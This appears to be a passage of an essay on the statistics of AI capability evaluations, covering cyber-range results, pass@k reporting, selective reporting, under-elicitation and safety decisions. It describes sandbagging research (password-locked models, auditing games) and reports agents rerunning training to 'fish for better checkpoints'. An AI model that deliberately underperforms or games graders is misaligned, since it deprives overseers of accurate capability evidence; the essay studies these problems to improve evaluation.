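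The same evaluation has firmer evidence from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI likewise treats comparisons from the ranges as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks, because it has so few ranges.

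In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74% to 100%, so the result supports a claim about that rate as well as an existence claim. The difference between the two models would be significant even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts (p = 0.002).

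The interval from the 12 successes describes the success rate only under the conditions tested. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. A head start in every run would not make the interval wider or lower, so the 12 successes can't rule out that the model needed one.

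### Firefox: 181 successes against two

Saying that a model exploited Firefox "at least once" can tell readers little about how often it succeeds. Carlini and colleagues first gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained control of the processor's registers, a partial step towards an exploit, in 29 other cases.

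Both models equally meet the standard of an existence claim, since each wrote a working Firefox exploit in that test, but an attacker using Opus 4.6 would have had to sort through hundreds of failures. Even a large difference in the number of attempts is very unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose Mythos Preview had made ten times as many attempts as Opus 4.6. If the models were equally good, Opus 4.6 should still have produced about 17 of the 183 successes, and the chance of its producing two or fewer would be about one in 200,000.

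On the network range, one model finished three times and the other never did, which still left real doubt about which was better. Here the better model is clear without a statistical test, even though the older model did succeed.

### What counts as one attempt

The number of runs means little without the token limit for each. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a run on the cyber range The Last Ones, and 2.5 million for each of its short tasks when it wanted results comparable over time. One long run could therefore use as many tokens as 40 short ones. An agent that fails at one approach can use the remaining tokens to try others, so a single successful run may include many failed attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on this range, reports that performance rose with the amount of computation without levelling off.

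Organisations also choose different measures. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. AISI reports average success in single runs. Anthropic reports pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, for a test on smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. OpenAI reports pass@16 for its simulated networks. For its hacking exercises, it does 16 runs and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". A model that succeeds in 10% of runs on every task would score 10% by AISI's measure, 57% by Anthropic's, 72% by an ordinary pass@12 and 81% by pass@16. Choosing the best set of runs would raise the pass@12 figure further.

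These differences can produce false comparisons even on the same benchmark. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench (64%) at least once. Epoch AI lists Claude Mythos 5 at 36.7% on the same benchmark, but that is the share of individual runs that succeeded. The two figures don't show which model is better, though a reader who compared them directly might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead.

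There was similar confusion about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some people compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint, found them about equal, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version in April. AISI's two results also come from different versions, so they should not be combined into nine successes in 20. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into one index and put the stronger version about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap slightly, but the index comparison is better evidence of a difference than three versus six completed runs on one network.

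### Which successes people report

All these calculations assume the reader knows about every run. Fisher insisted on counting the lady's failed sessions, and the same rule applies to failed runs across tasks, models and laboratories.

Suppose 20 teams each do ten runs of a task on which a model's success rate is 1%, and only teams with a success publish. There is an 87% chance that at least one team will publish. The published success rates will average about 10.5%, more than ten times the true rate. Every team will have reported its runs accurately, and no reader could discover the problem from any single report.

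A single team can exaggerate the success rate if it stops at the first success and reports one success in however many runs that took. It will sometimes report one in one and sometimes one in 30, but if the true rate is 10%, its estimates will average about 26%. AISI has released a tool, optstop, which according to AISI continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. A stopping rule based on precision is less likely to favour successes than one that stops as soon as the model succeeds.

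Evaluators also have to decide which runs to exclude. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the other model that solved Zero Energy, completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. If the evaluators exclude that run, the model has a perfect record and an interval of 72% to 100%. If they count it as a failure, the interval is 62% to 99.8%. Excluding it seems reasonable because the model didn't cause the fault. The published account includes the twelfth run, so readers who disagree can redo the calculation. Excluding runs becomes a problem when an evaluator checks only the failures for faults, because she will justifiably remove some failures but keep lucky successes that also had faults.

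Choosing the comparison after seeing the results can have a larger effect than leaving out a run. AISI's April chart included six earlier models with runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens, none of which had completed the attack. Mythos Preview's three completions give p = 0.21 against Opus 4.6 alone, p = 0.03 against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together (20 runs), and p = 0.006 against all six models (40 runs). All three calculations are correct, but the last figure partly reflects how weak the oldest models were. An analyst who tried all three comparisons and published the smallest p-value would mislead readers about Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6.

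A company can choose the measure that suits its interests without making a false statement. It may prefer pass@k with a large k if it wants to sell a security product, or single runs with a small budget if it wants its model to stay below a danger threshold.

### Correcting for many tests

If an analyst tests 20 effects that don't exist, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be 0.25% or lower, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects, because only the smallest p-value has to meet the 5%/20 threshold. The next has to meet 5%/19, and so on until one fails.

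Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the expected share of false findings among those the analyst accepts. It suits a search through hundreds of tasks for signs of a new skill, where a few false leads do little harm because someone will check each one.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect, especially with only ten runs per model. The newer checkpoint's six completions in ten give p = 0.01 against Opus 4.6, which is significant if that was the only comparison. If AISI had compared the newer checkpoint separately with all six earlier models, Bonferroni's method would require a p-value below about 0.008, and none of the six comparisons would reach it. Holm's method would also find no significant difference, because its first step uses the same threshold. But the newer checkpoint finished six runs, while the earlier models finished none in 40. If AISI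 had planned a single comparison with the earlier models as a group, chance alone would produce such a result only about once in 76,000 cases. That test answers a broader question than whether the newer checkpoint beats Opus 4.6, but evaluators often want to know whether a new model can do what the previous generation could not.

More runs would also help, and they are not very expensive for this range. AISI estimated that a run at the full budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one requires 40 runs per model, which would cost about $6,800 for two models. An evaluator can also use the original ten runs to look for interesting differences, then test the most interesting one with fresh runs. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons because there is only one test.

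Corrections for luck hardly matter for an existence claim if the outcome is as unlikely to happen by accident as guessing a long random flag. Selective reporting does much more damage to claims about success rates and comparisons. For an existence claim, its main risk is that the one run published out of thousands is one that the grader marked as a success by mistake. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of attempts won't catch that mistake, so someone has to examine the successful run.

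## What a failure to elicit a capability establishes

When every run fails, the evaluator still can't conclude that the model can never complete the task. One genuine success would disprove that claim, but no finite number of failures can prove it. Fisher held that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". In *The Design of Experiments*, he also considered the claim that a taster is never wrong, which a single mistake would disprove but no finite number of correct cups could prove.

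An evaluator can still support the narrower claim that a model's success rate in one set-up is below a stated figure. If it fails 29 times in a row, for example, she can reject a rate of 10% at Fisher's 5% level, because a model with that rate would fail all 29 runs only 4.7% of the time.

A reliable procedure matters more for showing that a model lacks a capability than for showing that it has one. A genuine success counts even if the evaluation was clumsy, but a failure counts only if the evaluation would probably have produced a success from a model that had the capability. An evaluator who forgets to connect the model to the target network will record a failure every time, whatever the model can do, so repeating the test gives her no evidence about the model.

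Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability, and her evaluation never gives a false success. If the evaluation would detect the capability 90% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it would detect the capability only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 41%.

### How much a run of failures rules out

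As in the formula for pass@k, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any success rate above the limit would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Wang and colleagues' "null set" is based on this rule of thumb.

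After ten failures in ten runs, the upper limit on the success rate is 26%. The interval given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, which also failed all ten runs, went up to 31% because it was two-sided and split the 5% chance of error between its two ends. Someone who only wants to know how high the rate could be can put the whole 5% at the top, which gives the lower limit of 26%.

| Runs, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in ten more runs at that rate |
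|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 1% takes 299 runs, all of them failures. A full attempt at the 32-step network attack costs about $85, so the runs would cost roughly $25,000 in total, and a single success would prevent them from showing a rate that low.

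An attacker can also make repeated attempts. If the success rate is at the upper limit, the chance of at least one success in another n runs is 95%, whatever n is. So an evaluator who has seen n failures can't rule out that an attacker who makes n attempts will very probably succeed. To be 95% confident that an attacker with ten attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator would need 585 failures, or about 58 for each attempt the attacker makes. Few evaluations of long tasks include nearly that many runs.

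### What the limit leaves out

The upper limit applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. More runs of that set-up don't extend the limit to other prompts, other scaffolds or bigger budgets. If a bad scaffold holds the model back, 300 failures give a precise measurement of its performance with that scaffold, which is below what the model can do. Evaluators call this under-elicitation.

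MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from what the model could see. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Its weights were the same in both tests, and rerunning the official scaffold any number of times would not have revealed the difference.

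Some evaluators knowingly accept under-elicitation. AISI acknowledges that the 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold it uses for its short hacking tasks understate what the models can do. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

A fixed, modest set-up is therefore good for comparing models but poor for showing that a model lacks a capability. If two models are both limited to 2.5 million tokens, the comparison can be fair even though neither does its best. A claim that a model lacks a capability doesn't rest on a comparison, so the evaluator must have tried hard to make the model succeed, with the budget and tools a determined attacker would have, and must report what she tried.

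A claim that a model lacks a capability can also become outdated if the model is trained further. The developer may continue its training, or someone with access to the weights may train it on the task it failed.

### Cooling Tower, unsolved in April and solved in May

AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", illustrates several of these gaps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical machinery. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April 2026. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections.

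A model that never reaches the industrial equipment will fail whether or not it could have attacked that equipment. Suppose a model gets through the IT sections in 5% of its runs and always completes the attack when it does. There is a 60% chance that ten runs would contain no completed attack. Such an evaluation has very little power as a test of the industrial skill, although it may be a good test of the whole attack. An evaluator who wanted to test the industrial skill could start some runs just past the point where the model gets stuck.

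In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. Until then, no model had shown that the range could be completed, so the task itself might have been broken. The three successes removed that doubt weeks after the earlier failure was made public.

The Cooling Tower results alone would be weak evidence that the newer checkpoint had gained a capability the older one lacked. AISI's April report doesn't give the number of attempts at Cooling Tower, but if there were ten, both checkpoints could have had the same 15% success rate. At that rate, ten runs would produce no successes about 20% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, because it also did better on the 32-step attack and other tests.

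The name "Mythos Preview" added to the problem because it covered both checkpoints that Epoch AI distinguished. A reader who generalized the April failure to Mythos Preview as a whole would have applied it to a stronger checkpoint that AISI had not yet tested. AISI similarly concluded from its own results that its estimates can change with later iterations of one model, even without a new release. A claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore include the checkpoint and a date.

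### Models that hold back, and how to check for it

A model may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that a model could do badly or refuse in public evaluations and show stronger capabilities once it is in use. A count of failures is less informative when a model is sandbagging than when the scaffold is bad. A bad scaffold may still allow an occasional success, but a model that recognises the test and always holds back will fail 300 times out of 300, however capable it is.

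One defence is a positive control, a case in which the capability is known to be present. If the evaluation doesn't detect it there, failures elsewhere are only weak evidence that the capability is absent. For a hacking task, a simple control is a script that carries out a known solution in the same environment. If the script succeeds, the flag is reachable and the grader works, but the evaluation might still fail to bring out the skill in a model that is hiding it.

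Researchers can build a control for that too. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) took models that could do a task and trained them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew the models still had the skill because they used it when given the password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, as an evaluator would have to. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and needs no demonstrations, also often worked.

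In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which had learned to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model was good at imitating a weaker one. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

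That last problem matters much less for an absence claim. If one demonstration turns failure into success, the absence claim is wrong whether the model's first failures came from deceit or from a poor prompt. A single demonstration is unlikely to teach a model a complicated skill from nothing, and even if it did, an attacker who could train the model would get the same benefit.

The formula for failures also works for controls. Suppose an evaluator's method recovers the skill in all ten password-locked models she tries it on. The one-sided 95% lower limit on her detection rate is 74%, so she can't rule out that the method would miss one such model in four. If she recovers the skill in 59 out of 59, the lower limit is 95%.

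These figures apply only to models like the controls. Researchers installed the locks by ordinary training, which may remove such locks more easily than it would change a model that had learned on its own when to fail. Demonstrations also have to come from a person or model that can already do the task. If none has ever completed a particular attack, the evaluator may have to use a related task and argue that the result carries over.

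### A laboratory trial with nine finishers

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help, and when they find no benefit, the resulting claim is that the model did not help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks either with access to language models or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

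The completion rate was lower with the models than without them, but the difference is far from significant. Only nine people finished, and a standard approximation puts the ratio of the two completion rates at 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

The trial's power depends on the size of the effect. If 6.6% of people finished without help and models doubled that rate, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time. It would detect a tripling about two-thirds of the time and a fivefold increase more than 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 530 people in each group.

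Behavioural science usually guards more against false alarms than against missed effects. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should do the reverse, because missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it. The 95% figure puts a number on Fisher's "rarely fail". The trial was big enough by that standard for their example of a worrying effect, a fivefold increase in performance, but it is much less reassuring for someone who would worry about a doubling.

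They also want researchers to use an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. The researcher first states the range of effects she would consider harmless. She then runs two one-sided tests, one with the null hypothesis that the effect lies at or above the top of the range and the other with the null hypothesis that it lies at or below the bottom. If she rejects both, she can claim that the effect is inside the range. This avoids Fisher's asymmetry because the dangerous effect is now the null hypothesis, which the data can disprove.

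For a safety claim, only the top of the range matters much. The trial's counts give a one-sided p of about 0.002 for the hypothesis that models multiply the completion rate by five and about 0.08 for the hypothesis that they double it, so we can reject the first hypothesis but not the second. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, a distinction that the phrase "no significant difference" leaves out.

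The results on individual tasks are a reason to take a moderate effect seriously. People with access to language models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without access. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. But small gains on several tasks can add up to a larger gain for someone who has to complete all of them, and too few people finished for the trial to show this.

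Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that a strict correction for multiple comparisons favours a researcher who claims there is no effect, because it makes real effects harder to detect. They call for lenient corrections and for publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

The participants used models from mid-2025, so even a trial of a thousand people would not have shown what a later model could do, or what a novice could do after months of practice using one.

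### Two models and one human invention

Claims that a model can't do AI research are harder to test, because each run is expensive and the outcome is a matter of degree. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise one such test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans that neither agent had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

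Neither agent's method came close to matching SDPO's gain over the baseline. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it slowed training. Adjusting for time and removing gains that didn't count reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better (Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"), and a less careful grader might have recorded a success.

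An agent may run many experiments on a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours, but they all count as a single run if the agent starts fresh only once. With one run for each model, the upper limit on each model's chance of matching SDPO would be 95%, and with five it would be 45%. A best score of 15% is more informative than knowing only that the model failed, because a model that often matched SDPO would probably not fall so far short on a typical run. How much more informative depends on how much the score varies between runs.

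Epoch AI also tested models that knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 was given the paper's text in a separate experiment. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. None of the three models matched the published figure. Owen and Bye infer that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

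This resembles a positive control but isn't one, because nobody knew beforehand that these models could implement the method. Owen and Bye's explanation fits their failure, but it could also be that the published score is hard for anyone to reach in this test environment. If a researcher implemented SDPO in the same environment with the same 3,000 hours and got the published gain, that would rule out the second explanation.

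The standard was also high. SDPO is a success that human researchers chose to publish, and most human teams with the same budget and no knowledge of it would presumably have failed to match it too. Running the test on a few such teams would show how often it detects a real ability to do research. Without that comparison, the results support only the claim that these two models didn't match one good human method in this set-up. Owen and Bye's broader conclusion, that AI is far from automating AI research, may have been right when they wrote it, but it needs evidence from more methods and more runs. They plan to repeat and expand the test.

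### A model of missed dangers

Evaluators usually run many tests of varying difficulty, so the chance of a miss depends on the whole collection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place every test on a single scale of danger, y, and assume that the AI system has a true level, y_t, which rises as AI improves. A function r(y) gives the sensitivity of the tests at each level. They also assume there are no false positives, so tests above the true level never detect the danger. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects the danger.

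For the estimate to come out at or below some level y, every test between y and the true level has to miss. If the evaluator cuts that stretch of the scale into thin slices of width du, the tests in each slice miss with probability 1 − r(u)du, and multiplying over all the slices gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If r is a constant k, the chance of missing that a system has crossed a danger threshold y* is exp(−k(y_t − y*)). This has the same form as the formula for n failed runs, with test sensitivity in place of repetition. On average, the estimate falls below the true level y_t by about 1/k. A failure to detect a danger therefore gives a lower bound on the danger, and the bound is looser when the tests are less sensitive.

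Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5, using numbers chosen only as examples. They compare two sets of tests, one with a quarter of the other's sensitivity. Even when the system reaches level 10, the weaker set has just under a 10% chance of missing that it crossed the threshold. If evaluators have hardly any tests above level 6, that chance rises to 40% for the weaker set and is about 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold is above the level where tests become scarce, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Good tests of lesser dangers don't help in that case, because a system that passes them all may be just above the level they test or far beyond it.

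The assumption that difficulty and danger lie on a single scale is doubtful. In Cooling Tower, the model got stuck on the IT steps, though the industrial steps may be more dangerous. The assumption of no false positives doesn't always hold either, because graders sometimes pass failed runs, as NIST found when models knocked a server offline. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would be a useful extension.

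For claims that a capability is absent, the bigger weakness is that the formula multiplies the chances of a miss as if the tests failed independently. Under that assumption, five tests that each detect a capability half the time would all miss it only 3% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the model is sandbagging on all five, or that all five use the same bad scaffold, the chance that they all miss it rises to 22.5%, and adding more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 20%. Bova and colleagues do list incentives to underperform among the barriers to testing, and they expect those incentives to reduce sensitivity at the higher levels of danger, where evaluators need it most.

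They also admit that it will usually be hard to put accurate numbers on r. Password-locked models could provide some of these numbers. An evaluator could lock skills at several levels of difficulty and count how often her tests find each one. She would need to run all the tests on the same locked models to see whether they miss the same skills.

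## Whether safety decisions should wait for a reliable procedure

A company that has seen a model complete one attack, or fail a dozen tests of unknown sensitivity, still has to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. It could restrict the model only once evaluators have a procedure that rarely fails to show the capability, or it could act on weaker evidence and keep testing.

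### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting is that a company should not restrict a model until there is a procedure outsiders can repeat, because they cannot otherwise check the claim that the model is dangerous. On this view, isolated results often mislead, and false alarms do harm because restrictions take useful abilities away from honest users and people stop believing warnings that come to nothing.

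Isolated results can mislead, but reruns mainly rule out luck. If the concern is a faulty grader, reading the transcript may be more informative than waiting for another ten runs.

The drawbacks of restrictions are easier to document. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted queries on some risky topics to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) admitted that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. The next version, Fable 5.1, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic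 offers to vetted users with looser safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Those were false alarms about users' requests. The lost points come with some protection if the underlying model really can help attackers, but users lose them for no benefit if the company was wrong about the model. Anthropic removed most of the biology blocks within two months, so this kind of mistake is partly reversible. Lost credibility may take longer to repair. Funders abandoned ape language research after Terrace showed how weak its best-known results were.

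The premise about outsiders is true of claims about success rates, which outsiders can check only by doing more runs or trusting somebody's count. But they can test a discovery such as the FreeBSD flaw without the model, so the premise is false in that case.

### The case against waiting

The opposing view is that a company should act before anyone can meet Fisher's criterion. An attacker can retry and keep whatever works, so a capability that appears in one run out of ten may already be useful to him. Missing a dangerous capability may also do far more harm than a false alarm. Finally, the procedure may become reliable only after the danger is present, since whatever lets evaluators produce the result on demand will probably let other people do so too.

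The history of Mythos Preview gives some support to the premise about timing. Anthropic gave its partners the stronger checkpoint in April, but AISI didn't publish its results for that checkpoint until May, so the public evidence came after the model was in use. This probably did little harm, because the partners were given the model to defend software.

The premise is easy to overstate, though, because a reliable procedure doesn't require a reliable model. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the network attack costs $85, so 20 runs would cost $1,700, and an evaluator can do them in parallel. Waiting for them would probably delay a decision by only days.

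For some capabilities, however, there is no good test to wait for. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that most of the company's evaluations of autonomy were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show that they lacked the ability to do AI research. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 included a survey that asked staff whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. A company in that position would learn little from repeating its old tests.

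### When an attacker can try again

Retrying works best when attempts are cheap and the attacker can easily see which one succeeded. An attacker using a model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average. On AISI's practice network, where each attempt costs $85, a completed attack would cost him about $850 with a model that succeeds 10% of the time and about $8,500 with one that succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker looking for flaws in a program anyone can download can work on his own copy, where failures have no consequences.

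Failures matter more on somebody else's network, because a clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker shut out for good with probability d. His chance of ever getting in is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker eventually succeeds 69% of the time when one failure in 20 shuts him out, but only 18% of the time when half of them do. Good defences at one company do less to reduce the value of retrying for a criminal who doesn't care whom he robs than for a spy with a single target, because the criminal can move on to the next company.

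Retrying is much harder in a laboratory. An attempt may take weeks, use up scarce materials and depend on the worker's practical skill. If each attempt took six weeks and had a 10% chance of success, a worker making one attempt at a time would need more than three years for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The worker also may not know whether a failure was due to the instructions or their own technique.

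An attacker also can't simply ask the model for ten plans and pick the best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was poorly calibrated about how novel its ideas were and which technical details mattered. If the model can't distinguish good plans from bad ones, an expert has to, and an attacker who already has an expert needs the model less. Heelan had a similar problem when o3 reported many software flaws that didn't exist, but a program can often test a reported flaw in minutes.

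The retry argument is weaker in biology, but it still applies because a well-funded weapons programme could run several laboratory attempts at once. The case against waiting there has to rest mainly on how much harm a single success could do.

The wait for a reliable procedure is also longer in biology. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, notes that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. An evaluator can't do 20 of those in an afternoon. Retries add less to the danger of delay in biology than in software, but a company that insists on a reliable procedure may have to wait months for one, whereas in software one can often be found quickly.

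### How much evidence is enough to act

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the standard for saying a capability exists is also the standard for acting on it. A company can use different standards for the two. It can use Fisher's criterion to decide when to claim a demonstration, but whether to take precautions also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. Her team then produces a success record, meaning a logged and scored result in which the model appears to have used the capability. She would expect such a record 30% of the time if the model has the capability, and 2% of the time if it doesn't, because shortcuts, unrecorded hints and faulty graders can also produce one. The record is therefore 15 times as likely if the model has the capability.

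She multiplies her starting odds of 5 to 95 by 15 and gets 75 to 95, a probability of 44%. After one success record, she still thinks the capability is slightly more likely to be absent than present, so she can hardly call it demonstrated. A second, independent success record brings the odds to 1,125 to 95, a probability of 92%.

If missing a real capability is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and q is the probability that the capability is real, precautions are worthwhile when 50q is greater than 1 − q. That happens when q is above 1/51, or about 2%, so a probability of 44% easily justifies them.

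In fact, she should have taken precautions when her estimate was 5%, before the team had any success. A failed evaluation is 70% likely if the capability is real and 98% likely if it isn't, so three independent failures would lower her estimate from 5% to 1.9%, just below the threshold for acting. On these numbers, the company needs evidence to justify leaving the precautions out.

That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 50, which is invented and should differ between precautions. Logging suspicious requests costs little, while cancelling a model may cost billions. The more a false alarm would cost, the higher the probability required for action.

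| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above | Evidence that would be enough in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2% | None beyond the initial 5% |
| 10 times | 9% | One success record |
| Twice | 33% | One success record |
| Equal | 50% | Two independent success records |

A company can respond to a result by taking easy precautions immediately and saving more disruptive ones, such as cancelling the model, for stronger evidence. Timing also matters, because a company can loosen a filter after a false alarm but can't take back published weights.

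The second step of the calculation assumes independence. Suppose instead that the 2% comes entirely from a fault in the grader that, if present, passes the model every time. A model without the capability then has a 2% chance of passing twice, instead of 2% of 2%. A model with the capability has about a 10% chance, including the cases where the grader is faulty. The odds that the model has the capability become 25 to 95, so the second record lowers the probability from 44% to about 21%. This happens because a model that succeeds only 30% of the time would usually have failed the second test, which makes the fault a better explanation of a perfect record. Precautions that make sense at 2% still make sense at 21%, but those that require 33% no longer do.

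A better objection from a supporter of waiting is that each false alarm can become more harmful as they accumulate. Suppose a company suspects 20 different capabilities, each with a 3% probability of being real. If it acts on all 20, it should expect 19.4 false alarms on average, with a loss of one unit each. If it ignores them all, it should expect 0.6 real capabilities and a loss of 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, so acting is better. But if a long series of false alarms makes each of them 55% more harmful, because customers leave or officials stop listening, ignoring them all becomes slightly better. The calculation also assumes that precautions prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only a fifth of it, the probability above which acting is better rises from 2% to 9%.

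Neither objection shows that a company should always wait, but they do give the company a reason to describe an early precaution as provisional and publish the evidence for it. If it announces that a capability is "demonstrated" whenever the probability passes 2%, nearly all of its announcements near that level will be wrong.

### What developers' policies require

Developers' safety policies mostly do not require a full demonstration of a dangerous capability before any precaution is taken. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of "bottlenecks", the obstacles that experts think stand between an attacker and severe harm. For example, if novices usually fail because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators test whether a model can supply it. If the model removes the known bottlenecks, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or simulate the threat more realistically. The developer can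 therefore act on a result about one part of an attack before anyone has shown that the model can support the whole attack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) sets four capability thresholds, which differ in what the company must believe before they apply.

| Danger | What meets the threshold | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background | Present ability |
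| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can do the work of the rare experts such a project would otherwise need | Present ability |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | It is plausible that widely trusted AI systems could carry it out | Plausibility |
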